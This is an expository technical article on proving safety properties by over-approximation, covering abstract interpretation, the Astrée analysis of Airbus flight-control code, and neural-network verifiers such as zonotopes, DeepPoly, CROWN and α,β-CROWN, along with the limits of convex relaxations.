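# Proving that AI agents cannot behave harmfully by over-approximating what they can do

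## What it means to prove that a system never does something

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a system meets a written requirement. One branch works by over-approximation. An analyser computes a set certain to contain everything the system can do, then searches that set for harmful behaviour. If it finds none, the system cannot do that kind of harm on any input the analysis covered. If it finds some, the result is inconclusive, because the set may also contain behaviours the system can never show.

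Airbus has used the method on flight-control software since 2004. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, and *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, will meet more situations than anyone can test beforehand, and a proof would cover all of them.

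### Behaviours as sets

A state is a complete description of a system at one instant: the value of every variable in a program, say, or a car's position, heading and speed. A behaviour is the sequence of states that the system passes through in one run. The runs for every input the system might receive, taken together, are its set of behaviours. A safety property picks out a set of forbidden states and requires that no behaviour ever reaches one. "The program never divides by zero" is a safety property, and so is "the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian". ("The car eventually arrives" is not; promises of that kind need a different sort of proof.)

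Checking a safety property requires only the set of states that the system can reach. If $R$ is this set and $B$ is the set of forbidden states, the system is safe exactly when $R$ and $B$ share no states.

$R$ is hard to find. A program with a loop and a handful of numerical inputs can have far too many states to list. More generally, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, work by Church, Gödel and Turing in the 1930s implies that no mechanical method can always answer truthfully whether a program may show a given runtime behaviour. Patrick Cousot, who founded the theory of sound approximation with Radhia Cousot, writes in *Abstract Interpretation* that an automatic tool must, on some programs, run for ever, miss real errors or report errors that cannot happen.

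Over-approximation accepts the last of these. The analyser computes a larger set $R^\sharp$ that contains $R$ and is easy to describe. If $R^\sharp$ has no member in common with $B$, then neither does $R$, which completes the proof. An analysis is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. A false alarm is a reported violation that exists only in $R^\sharp$.

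A tool that raised an alarm on every program would be sound but useless, so the difficulty is in making a tool both sound and precise. The 1930s results also matter less for some systems than for others. A neural network that runs once, from input to output, performs a fixed number of operations, so the obstacle to an exact answer is the amount of computation required.

Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* illustrates the method with a shopping bill. Four items come to €14.20, but rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16. The rounded total can never be lower than the true one, so a shopper with €16 knows that the money is enough. A shopper with €15 gets a false alarm, because the rounded total is more than €15 even though the true total is less. Rounding each price up to the next half euro instead gives exactly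 €15, which removes the false alarm but makes the sums slightly harder.

### Abstraction, concretisation and the soundness condition

The Cousots set out abstract interpretation in a 1977 paper. The theory gives a general method for building a set like $R^\sharp$ and for showing that nothing is missing from it.

The method starts with an abstract domain, a family of simple shapes or labels, such as intervals, that stand for sets of values. An abstraction function $\alpha$ turns a set of concrete values into a member of the domain, so $\alpha(\{1, 2.5, 3\})$ is the interval $[1,3]$. A concretisation function $\gamma$ turns a member of the domain back into the set of all values it stands for, so $\gamma([1,3])$ is all the numbers from 1 to 3, including 2, which was not in the original set. Applying $\alpha$ and then $\gamma$ may add values but must never lose any.

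Next, each operation in the program needs a bounding rule, which carries an abstract shape through that operation. Let $F$ be the operation, applied to every value in a set, and $F^\sharp$ its bounding rule. The rule is sound if, for every abstract shape $a$,

$$F(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(F^\sharp(a)).$$

In words, the concrete result always lies inside the abstract one. Sound rules can be chained. Suppose a second operation $G$ with a sound rule $G^\sharp$ follows $F$. Then

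$$G(F(\gamma(a))) \subseteq G(\gamma(F^\sharp(a))) \subseteq \gamma(G^\sharp(F^\sharp(a))).$$

The left-hand inclusion holds because applying $G$ to a larger set gives a larger result, and the right-hand one holds because $G^\sharp$ is sound. So the designer of an analyser only has to get the rules right for the basic operations. Repeating this argument then establishes soundness for a program of a hundred thousand lines.

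At a branch, the analyser follows both sides and takes a shape that encloses both results. At a loop, it looks for a shape that another pass through the loop does not enlarge. Intervals could keep growing forever, so the analyser uses widening, which moves a growing bound outward in large jumps until the shape stops growing.

The difference $x - x$ is 0 for every number $x$ in $[1,3]$. The interval rule for subtraction, $[a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\, b-c]$, instead gives $[1-3,\, 3-1] = [-2,2]$. If the specification requires a result below 1, the analyser raises a false alarm because this interval contains values such as 1.5. The subtraction rule is exact for two unrelated numbers, but it is imprecise here because intervals can't record that both numbers are the same.

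If the specification had demanded a result below 3, the same loose interval would have passed, and the proof would have been just as valid. Imprecision makes a proof fail only when a forbidden state lies inside the computed set but outside the true one. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* gives a realistic example of a short control routine whose output always stays between −128 and 128. The analyser could establish only a range of −261 to 261, but that was more than enough to rule out an overflow.

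### What tests and statistics can establish

Testing approximates $R$ from the inside, since each test exhibits one real behaviour and any finite batch of tests yields a subset of what the system can do. Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave, works the same way with better-chosen inputs. Failures found this way are never false alarms, but a search that finds none does not show that untried inputs are safe. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues write in *Varieties of Static Analyzers* that run-time checks of programs "can prove the presence of errors, usually not their absence". They make the same objection to tools that read source code without running it but skip the parts that are hard to analyse. These tools are useful for finding bugs, but they do not prove a program is free of bugs when they find none.

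Random sampling supports a weaker conclusion about the untried inputs. If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ten thousand trials without a failure put it below about 0.03%, but an agent that acts a million times a day could still fail three hundred times a day within that bound. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the trials, and someone trying to make the agent fail will not choose inputs at random. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions both systems guaranteed to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Both kinds of assurance can be worth having, but a statistical bound allows failures that a proof would exclude.

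### Agents, and what a certificate rests on

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The environment is everything the actions affect and everything that feeds the next input. Joined together they form a closed loop. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\pi$ the policy, and $w_t$ whatever the agent does not control, such as wind or another driver, then

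$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t), w_t),$$

where $f$ describes how the environment responds. To over-approximate the loop, an analyser starts from a set of possible initial states and computes, step by step, a set that contains $f(s, \pi(s), w)$ for every state $s$ in the previous set and every $w$ it has agreed to allow for.

A proof about an agent is always a proof about the agent in a described environment, because the same steering policy, with the same network weights, may be safe on a dry road and deadly on ice. A certificate, the product of a successful verification, therefore depends on a specification of the inputs covered and the outcomes forbidden, a model of the system and its surroundings, and a checker that establishes that the model satisfies the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems around such guarantees, similarly divides the task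 into a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. It also calls for the world model itself to over-approximate the relevant effects of the system, "if feasible".

A flaw in the specification, the checker or the model can leave a certificate that looks complete but gives no protection. The specification may omit a harm, and people disagree about how to write one for an open-ended agent. The checker may have a bug. The model may leave out something that happens. This last risk existed even in the aviation work, where the surroundings were simpler. The analyser's ranges for sensor inputs and its limit on running time came from a configuration file, and Cousot and colleagues state that its results are correct only if those assumptions are. Somebody has to validate the assumptions by other means, and also show that the compiled program behaves like the analysed source code.

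### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control code

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket had to be destroyed in flight because of an arithmetic overflow in its software. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) credits the accident with renewing interest in formal verification. Five years later the Cousots and their colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began to write Astrée, an analyser for C programs. It is meant to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array.

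*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in June 2003) starts with an existing general analyser and a control program of 132,000 lines that had run for ten years without a run-time error. The analyser raised 1,200 alarms on the program, and given that record, practically all of them had to be false. The paper describes tracing alarms back to their causes and refining the analyser for each cause, which often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms at once. Some refinements required new abstract domains. Digital filters, for instance, rotate and shrink the set of possible values a little at each step. If the set is represented as a box, this always moves a corner outside the original box, whereas a suitable ellipse stays inside the original ellipse. By the time of the paper, 11 alarms were left, and only 3 on some versions of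 the program.

In November 2003, Astrée proved automatically, with no false alarms, that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, could have no run-time error. According to École Normale Supérieure, the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC and used 300 megabytes of memory. Cousot and colleagues also report no false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, the largest of which took just under twelve hours. The IEEE Control Systems Society reports that analyzing the A380's control code took 14 hours, again with no false alarms.

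Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear by hand. Users can't safely ignore the remaining alarms either. After each alarm, Astrée assumes that the program stops if the error really occurs, because an error such as a write past the end of an array could corrupt anything in memory. If an ignored alarm turns out to be a real error, Astrée may therefore have missed other errors that follow it.

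In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe the work of getting to zero alarms. They ran the tool on a control program of about 200,000 lines, at six hours a run, and got 467 alarms. A new option from Astrée's developers, which made widening less frequent, brought that down to 327. Many of the remainder came from one interpolation function, which divided by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differed by more than 1. But the analyser kept only a range for each index, not the fact that one index was always the other plus one, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. This is the $x - x$ problem in working avionics code. The engineers had the tool treat each value of the index separately, and 11 alarms were left. At least one of those was genuine, because the program divided by the sum of two hardware inputs and nothing guaranteed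 that the sum was not zero. The engineers eventually got this count to zero too.

One reason the case was unusually favourable is that nobody had to decide what counted as an error. The C standard leaves certain operations undefined, and the analyser can find every place in the source code where one might occur. Blanchet and colleagues chose the property partly for this reason, remarking that failure is hard to define without a formal specification. The proof covers only this kind of failure, so software with no run-time errors can still send the rudder the wrong way.

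The other is the style of the code. A tool had generated most of it from engineers' block diagrams, and every program repeated the same steps: read the inputs, compute, write the outputs and wait for the next clock tick. The programs never requested memory while running, and no function called itself, so Astrée could analyse each function afresh at every place that used it. Airbus's experience suggests that the analysis depended heavily on this regularity. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise to be practical, in which case Astrée's developers have to adapt it.

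Neural networks have a regular structure too, but their parameters are set by training, not designed to make the networks easy to bound. Urban works through a toy network with six inputs and twelve hidden units that decides whether an aircraft should land or go around. The specification requires one output to exceed the other whenever all the inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic shows only that the difference between the outputs lies between −6171.35 and 5000, so the analysis raises an alarm without determining whether the network can violate the specification.

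## How bounds are computed through a neural network

The simplest kind of neural network is a short program without loops. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes several weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum, which is an affine operation. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every result. Most of the work described here uses ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

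$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

To bound the outputs of a network made of affine operations and ReLUs, an analyser needs a bounding rule for each. It starts with a shape that contains the whole input region and applies the rules layer by layer, as it would for any other program, until it has a shape that contains every possible output.

### Local robustness

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer. Much of the work on verifying networks therefore tries to prove local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. The usual measure of distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. If $x_0$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ the allowed change, the input region is

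$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

The input set is a box with one interval per pixel. It contains every image that lies, pixel by pixel, between a slightly darkened copy of the original and a slightly lightened one. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the specification is that the correct class's score minus any other class's score stays above zero everywhere in the box.

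The box contains too many images to check one at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel would already give $2^{784}$ images. A successful proof covers every image in the box around one original image. A different picture of the same digit needs its own box and proof.

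### A network that computes a maximum

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$y = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [0,1].$$

If $x_1$ is the larger input, the ReLU returns $x_1 - x_2$ and the sum is $x_1$. Otherwise the ReLU returns 0 and the sum is $x_2$. So $y$ is the larger of the two inputs and can never exceed 1. Suppose the specification requires $y$ to stay below 1.2. The network always meets this requirement by at least 0.2, so any alarm is false. We write $d = x_1 - x_2$ and $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ for the intermediate values.

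### Intervals

The interval domain keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, the affine rule uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. The ReLU rule turns $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

$d$ lies in $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$, so $r$ lies in $[0,1]$, and $y = x_2 + r$ lies in $[0,2]$. The upper bound of 2 causes the analyser to raise a false alarm. An output of 2 would require $x_2 = 1$ and $r = 1$ together, but $r$ can only be 1 when $x_2$ is 0. The intervals do not record that $r$ depends on $x_2$.

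Interval analysis takes little more computation than running the network. According to a 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues, many verifiers therefore try it first and use a method that needs more computation only if it fails.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, where each symbol stands for an unknown value between −1 and 1. The two inputs become

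$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2.$$

The affine rule adds and scales these expressions term by term, without losing precision. It gives $d = 0.5e_1 - 0.5e_2$, in which the symbol $e_2$ preserves the dependence between $d$ and $x_2$. The rule also gives exactly 0 for $x - x$, which interval arithmetic failed to do in the earlier example. When the analyser needs a plain range, it takes the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which for $d$ is again $[-1,1]$.

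If the input $z$ of a ReLU has a range $[l,u]$ that is entirely positive, the output is $z$ itself. If the range is entirely negative, the output is 0. The difficult case is $l < 0 < u$, because the graph of the ReLU then has a bend inside the range and no zonotope fits it exactly. A common rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines:

$$\lambda z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \lambda z + \mu, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad \mu = \frac{-lu}{u-l}.$$

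The output is then $\lambda z + \mu/2 + (\mu/2)e$, where $e$ is a new noise symbol that covers the gap between the lines. For $d$, with $l=-1$ and $u=1$, both $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are 0.5, so

$$r = 0.25 + 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3,$$

$$y = x_2 + r = 0.75 + 0.25e_1 + 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3.$$

The upper bound on $y$ is 1.5, which is better than 2 because half of the $e_2$ term in $x_2$ has cancelled, but it still causes a false alarm. The range for $r$ alone has become worse. It is now $[-0.5, 1]$, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The zonotope gives a better bound on $y$ because it keeps the link between $r$ and $x_2$.

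*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought this domain to neural networks. Its analyser treats a ReLU as a branch in a program, bounding the positive and negative cases separately and then enclosing both results. In one test, each of the 84 brightest pixels in an image of the digit 8 could become any amount brighter, which gives more than $10^{1154}$ possible images. A single zonotope represents this set exactly, and passing it through the network once proved that the network classifies every image in the set as an 8. Unlike earlier sound analysers, AI2 could handle convolutional networks, the standard design for images. It analysed networks with up to 53,000 neurons (a neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes). Its successor DeepZ, described in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), added support for two other common nonlinear functions,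 tanh and sigmoid, and used approximations designed for neural networks.

### Linear bounds and the triangle relaxation

The two parallel lines enclose more than they need to. For a ReLU with output $r$ and an input $z$ in $[l,u]$, where $l < 0 < u$, the smallest convex shape around the graph is a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. Three inequalities describe it:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

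This is the triangle relaxation. A verifier can write these inequalities for every such ReLU, add the equations for the affine operations, and pass the problem to a linear programming solver, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints.

For the maximum network, the third inequality becomes $r \le (d+1)/2$, and the solver again returns 1.5, this time at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Both $d$ and the true $r$ are 0 at this input, but the triangle allows any $r$ up to 0.5. The real network outputs 1, so the input is not a counterexample.

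Linear programming is slow on large networks and hard to spread over the many small processors of a GPU. Two closely related methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, avoid it by keeping just one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. The upper bound is the top side of the triangle. The lower bound is a line through the origin,

$$r \ge \alpha z, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and every slope $\alpha$ in that range is sound. Singh, Gehr and colleagues explain that keeping both lower sides of the triangle could make the number of constraints explode as the analysis moves through the layers. DeepPoly chooses between slopes 0 and 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds, so it uses 0 when $u \le -l$ and 1 otherwise. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), the original CROWN paper, also chooses the lines separately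 for each neuron, and gives suitable lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU.

These bounds are useful because of back-substitution. Instead of putting numbers in immediately, the analyser starts with an expression for the output and replaces each neuron by its linear bound in terms of the layer before. It continues until only the inputs remain, and only then puts in their ranges. For the upper bound on $y$:

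$$y = x_2 + r \;\le\; x_2 + \frac{d+1}{2} \;=\; x_2 + \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5.$$

If the analyser had substituted $r \le 1$ at the first step, it would have got 2 again. In a larger network, some neurons have negative coefficients in the expression. To find an upper bound, the analyser replaces these neurons with their lower bounds, which is where the choice of $\alpha$ matters.

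Back-substitution takes more computation than any other part of the method. The triangle for each ReLU depends on $l$ and $u$, so the analyser usually runs a separate back-substitution for every neuron in the network. Singh and colleagues' monograph gives the computation for one neuron as the square of the widest layer's size times the number of layers, and notes that a tool can save time by stopping after a few layers, though the bounds are then looser. The rules themselves are short enough that *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) expresses all of DeepPoly in 13 lines of a specialised language, which also lets a computer check that bounding rules are sound.

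Zonotopes and linear bounds do equally well on the maximum network because both use the same upper line, but their results can differ on other networks. In an example from the 2025 monograph, a small classifier has two inputs that can each vary by 0.3, and the goal is to prove that the first of its two scores always stays higher. Intervals cannot prove this, but zonotopes prove a lead of at least 0.11, and linear bounds prove a lead of at least 0.2. Neither kind of shape contains the other in general, though the monograph reports that linear bounds are often more precise in practice.

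In that example, even the two successful methods fail if the analyser bounds each score separately, because the scores' ranges overlap. It has to bound the difference between the scores directly, so that errors common to both can cancel. Verifiers commonly do this by adding the specification to the network as a final affine layer.

### Splitting into cases

All three domains raise a false alarm when used to check whether $y$ stays below 1.2. Splitting the problem on the sign of $d$ removes the false alarm. When $d \ge 0$, the ReLU returns $d$, so $y = x_2 + x_1 - x_2 = x_1$, which is at most 1. When $d < 0$, the ReLU returns 0, so $y = x_2$, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the upper bound is exactly 1 and the property holds.

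This split helps zonotopes and linear bounds, which can both cancel the two $x_2$ terms. Intervals don't benefit because, in the first case, $r$ and $x_2$ still each range over $[0,1]$, so the upper bound on their sum is 2.

Cutting up the input region does tighten interval bounds. If the range of $x_2$ is cut into eight equal slices, then on a slice from $a$ to $a + \tfrac18$ the interval rule gives $r \le 1-a$, and therefore $y \le 1.125$, which is enough to prove the property. This works well with two inputs, but cutting each of 784 pixels in half would produce $2^{784}$ pieces. Verifiers therefore usually split on the signs of neurons for images, though cutting up the input is often practical for controllers, whose input may be a handful of positions and speeds.

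Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier bounds the whole problem, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each. It sets aside any case it has proved and splits the others again. The bound for the whole problem is the worst bound among the cases. A neuron whose range $[l,u]$ does not cross zero is already linear and never needs a split. The other neurons are called unstable, and $n$ of them can produce up to $2^n$ cases, so the method is practical only when the verifier can prove most cases after a few splits. Verifiers therefore usually choose which neuron to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the bound.

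A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a real violation. In a single pass, the methods described so far are sound but incomplete, so they may return "unknown". Branch and bound can make them complete for ReLU networks, because once the sign of every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is linear within each case. However, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance efficiently, so verification may take impractically long. In practice, complete verifiers run with a time limit and also return "unknown" when it expires.

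### α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It grew out of two papers from 2020 and 2021, when most branch-and-bound verifiers still ran a linear programming solver on every case. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of that work with back-substitution, which a GPU can run on many cases at once. Back-substitution alone gives much looser bounds, so the paper tightened them by optimising the slopes $\alpha$.

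The slopes make no difference to the upper bound on $y$, which uses only the top of the triangle. They do matter for another true property of the same network, that $y$ is never below the average of its two inputs. To prove this, a verifier needs a lower bound of zero or more on the difference:

$$y - \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} \;\ge\; x_2 + \alpha(x_1 - x_2) - \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac12\right)(x_1 - x_2).$$

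With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the two slopes allowed in DeepPoly, the minimum of the right-hand side over the input box is −0.5, which causes a false alarm. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the minimum is 0, and the proof succeeds without splitting.

A real network has a slope for every unstable neuron, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent, in small steps like those used to train networks. Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, the verifier can stop the search at any point and still have a valid bound, though it may be looser. Xu and colleagues also found that optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than a linear programming solver. This is because the slopes also affect the ranges $[l,u]$ of neurons in the middle of the network, and therefore the triangles, whereas the solver treats those ranges as fixed.

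Plain back-substitution has another weakness, which appears after a split. Suppose the verifier tries to prove the property about the average by splitting on the sign of $d$, without changing the slopes. In the case $d \ge 0$, the difference is exactly $(x_1 - x_2)/2$. Back-substitution minimises this over the whole box, ignoring the condition $x_1 \ge x_2$, and gets −0.5 at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. That point is outside the case, since $d$ is −1 there. The other case fails in the same way, and there are no neurons left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this kind of bounding is incomplete, and they called a linear programming solver when the method could make no further progress.

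Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the solver by attaching a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to each split. In the case $d \ge 0$, the verifier subtracts $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ from the expression. Within this case $x_1 - x_2$ is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the value, and the minimum of the new expression over the whole box is still a valid lower bound for the case:

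$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} - \beta(x_1 - x_2) \;=\; \left(\tfrac12 - \beta\right)(x_1 - x_2).$$

Setting $\beta = \tfrac12$ gives 0. The other case works the same way with the sign reversed, which completes the proof. The verifier optimises the multipliers along with the slopes, and again any permitted values give a sound bound. If no input can satisfy all the splits at once, the bound can rise without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier discards the case. Wang and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

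Each bound in this scheme takes little computation, and a GPU computes large batches of them together. Wang and colleagues compared running times on 100 robustness properties of a small network that classifies colour photographs, allowing one hour for each property. BaBSR, an older verifier based on linear programming, examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property, took 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3%. Part of this gain comes from the hardware, since BaBSR ran on CPUs, but β-CROWN was designed to make use of a GPU possible.

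*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current tool typically handles a problem. It first searches for a real violation by following the gradient from many starting points towards inputs that break the specification. If it finds one, the property is false. Otherwise it computes bounds once for the whole input region, and if those are too loose, it starts branch and bound. It can process tens of thousands of cases at once, and it keeps searching for violations inside these smaller cases, where they may be easier to find.

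### What current versions add

The tools of 2018 to 2021 established the main techniques, and later versions have made them tighter and more general. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the additions to α,β-CROWN, which won that year. The tool now uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and it can branch on nonlinear functions other than ReLU. Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, removes parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and uses what remains to tighten the ranges of neurons inside the network. On one family of control problems, this cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half. For small networks, the tool can also pass the problem to an exact solver that treats the sign of each ReLU's input as a yes-or-no variable.

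Some verifiers still use zonotopes. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a tool that combines several kinds of zonotope with branch and bound, which makes it complete for ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, passes batches of zonotopes through a network on a GPU. It splits on inputs and neurons at the same time, and repeatedly narrows the part of the input region where a violation could still lie.

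Bounding a network takes more memory than running it, and some of the latest work addresses this problem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the computation over several GPUs, with techniques that developers already use to train models too large for one GPU.

The most important extension for agents is that α,β-CROWN now accepts functions other than neural networks. Li and colleagues explain that it can handle any function built from operations for which it has linear bounds, including multiplication, division and trigonometric functions. For example, when $x$ and $y$ each lie in a known range, the product $xy$ has standard linear bounds, which serve the same purpose as the triangle for ReLU. A user can therefore write the policy $\pi$ and the environment's response $f$ as one function, $f(x, \pi(x))$, and compute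 bounds on the next state that hold for every current state $x$ in a given box.

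## Precision lost to approximation and the cost of recovering it

A sound bound can be far from the true value. Let $U$ be the highest output a network produces anywhere in an input region, and $U^\sharp$ the upper bound that a verifier computes. The gap $U^\sharp - U$ measures the precision lost. If the specification requires every output to stay below $T$, a network that meets it has a margin of $T - U$, and the proof succeeds only when the gap is smaller than the margin. The maximum network had a margin of 0.2, but linear bounds left a gap of 0.5, so the proof failed.

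Nobody knows $U$ for a large network, so researchers bound it from below and above. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard search for violations, finds inputs with high outputs, and $U$ is at least the highest output found. The gap between $U$ and $U^\sharp$ is therefore at most $U^\sharp$ minus that output.

### Where precision goes

Some of the loss comes from relaxing single neurons. For an unstable ReLU with input range $[l,u]$, the triangle relaxation rises furthest above the true graph at $z = 0$, by $-lu/(u-l)$. This gap is 0.5 for the range $[-1,1]$ but only about 0.09 for $[-0.1,1]$, so a neuron whose range barely crosses zero adds little error.

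The triangle also loses precision because it bounds each neuron's output separately. Suppose two neurons have identical weights, so their outputs $r_1$ and $r_2$ are always equal. If their common input $z$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, the triangle allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5 when $z = 0$. It doesn't require the two outputs to be equal, so the computed upper bound on $r_1 - r_2$ is 0.5, although the true value is always 0.

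Depth then multiplies the damage. An example in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* starts with two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes their sum and their difference. Adding these two results gives $2x_1$, which lies in $[-2,2]$, but interval arithmetic gives $[-4,4]$. If twenty layers each take the sum and difference of the previous two values, the true range grows to ±1,024 and the interval to about ±1,000,000. Back-substitution would make no error here, because every step is affine. In a real network, though, unstable neurons add slack at each layer, which widens the ranges in the next layer and therefore its triangles. (The steps of an agent's closed loop compound errors in a similar way.)

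### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) examined how much a better choice of bounding lines could tighten the bounds in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They considered every method that relaxes each neuron's nonlinear function separately, by enclosing its graph over a known input range in a convex shape. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For ReLU, the smallest such shape is the triangle, so the tightest result in this class comes from a linear programming solver that uses the triangle at every unstable neuron, both to compute the neurons' input ranges and to compute the final bound. DeepPoly and CROWN cannot beat this result, and optimised slopes cannot either unless the verifier also splits cases or adds constraints from outside the class.

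This ceiling is a serious limit only if it is low. Salman and colleagues computed it exactly for networks trained normally or robustly on MNIST and on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, using more than 22 years of CPU time. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap to the PGD results. The evidence that the ceiling is low therefore comes from experiments on particular networks, since the theorem proves only that it exists.

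*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle relates a neuron's output only to the weighted sum $z$, while the new relaxation relates it to each of the inputs in that sum. In the maximum network this adds the inequality $r \le 1 - x_2$, which gives the exact bound $y \le 1$ without any splitting. A neuron with many inputs has far too many inequalities to list, so the paper's two algorithms search for useful ones. The faster algorithm proved more properties than the best possible method under the barrier.

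Another way to reduce this loss is to relax several neurons jointly. For the two identical neurons above, a joint relaxation can include the equation $r_1 = r_2$, which removes the false difference. But convexity limits how precise a joint relaxation can be. Let $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ for $z$ in $[-1,1]$. At least one is always 0 and neither is negative, so the smaller is always 0. But the pair can be $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and any convex shape that contains both points also contains $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the next layer computes the smaller of $a$ and $b$, even an exact treatment of that layer returns an upper bound of at least 0.5.

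A relaxation that covers both layers together avoids this error. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that the problem returns in other networks, and they call the result a universal convex barrier. They also show that completeness can be restored by adding a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons to the network or by cutting the input region into convex pieces. Neither method makes verification fast in general. If both the construction and the joint relaxation were always fast to compute, together they would solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

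The same trade-off appears outside linear programming. Semidefinite relaxations constrain both neuron values and their products, which takes more computation. Rosen (2026) reports in *$(\text{DNN})^2$* that these relaxations can also leave large gaps, and that a known exact formulation is NP-hard to solve. Rosen's method solves an intermediate problem that is tighter than the standard semidefinite relaxation, and its bounds often match the exact answer.

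### Networks that are easy to bound

The methods discussed so far take the network as given and vary the relaxation. But many networks compute the same function, and a developer could in principle choose one that a simple analysis bounds exactly.

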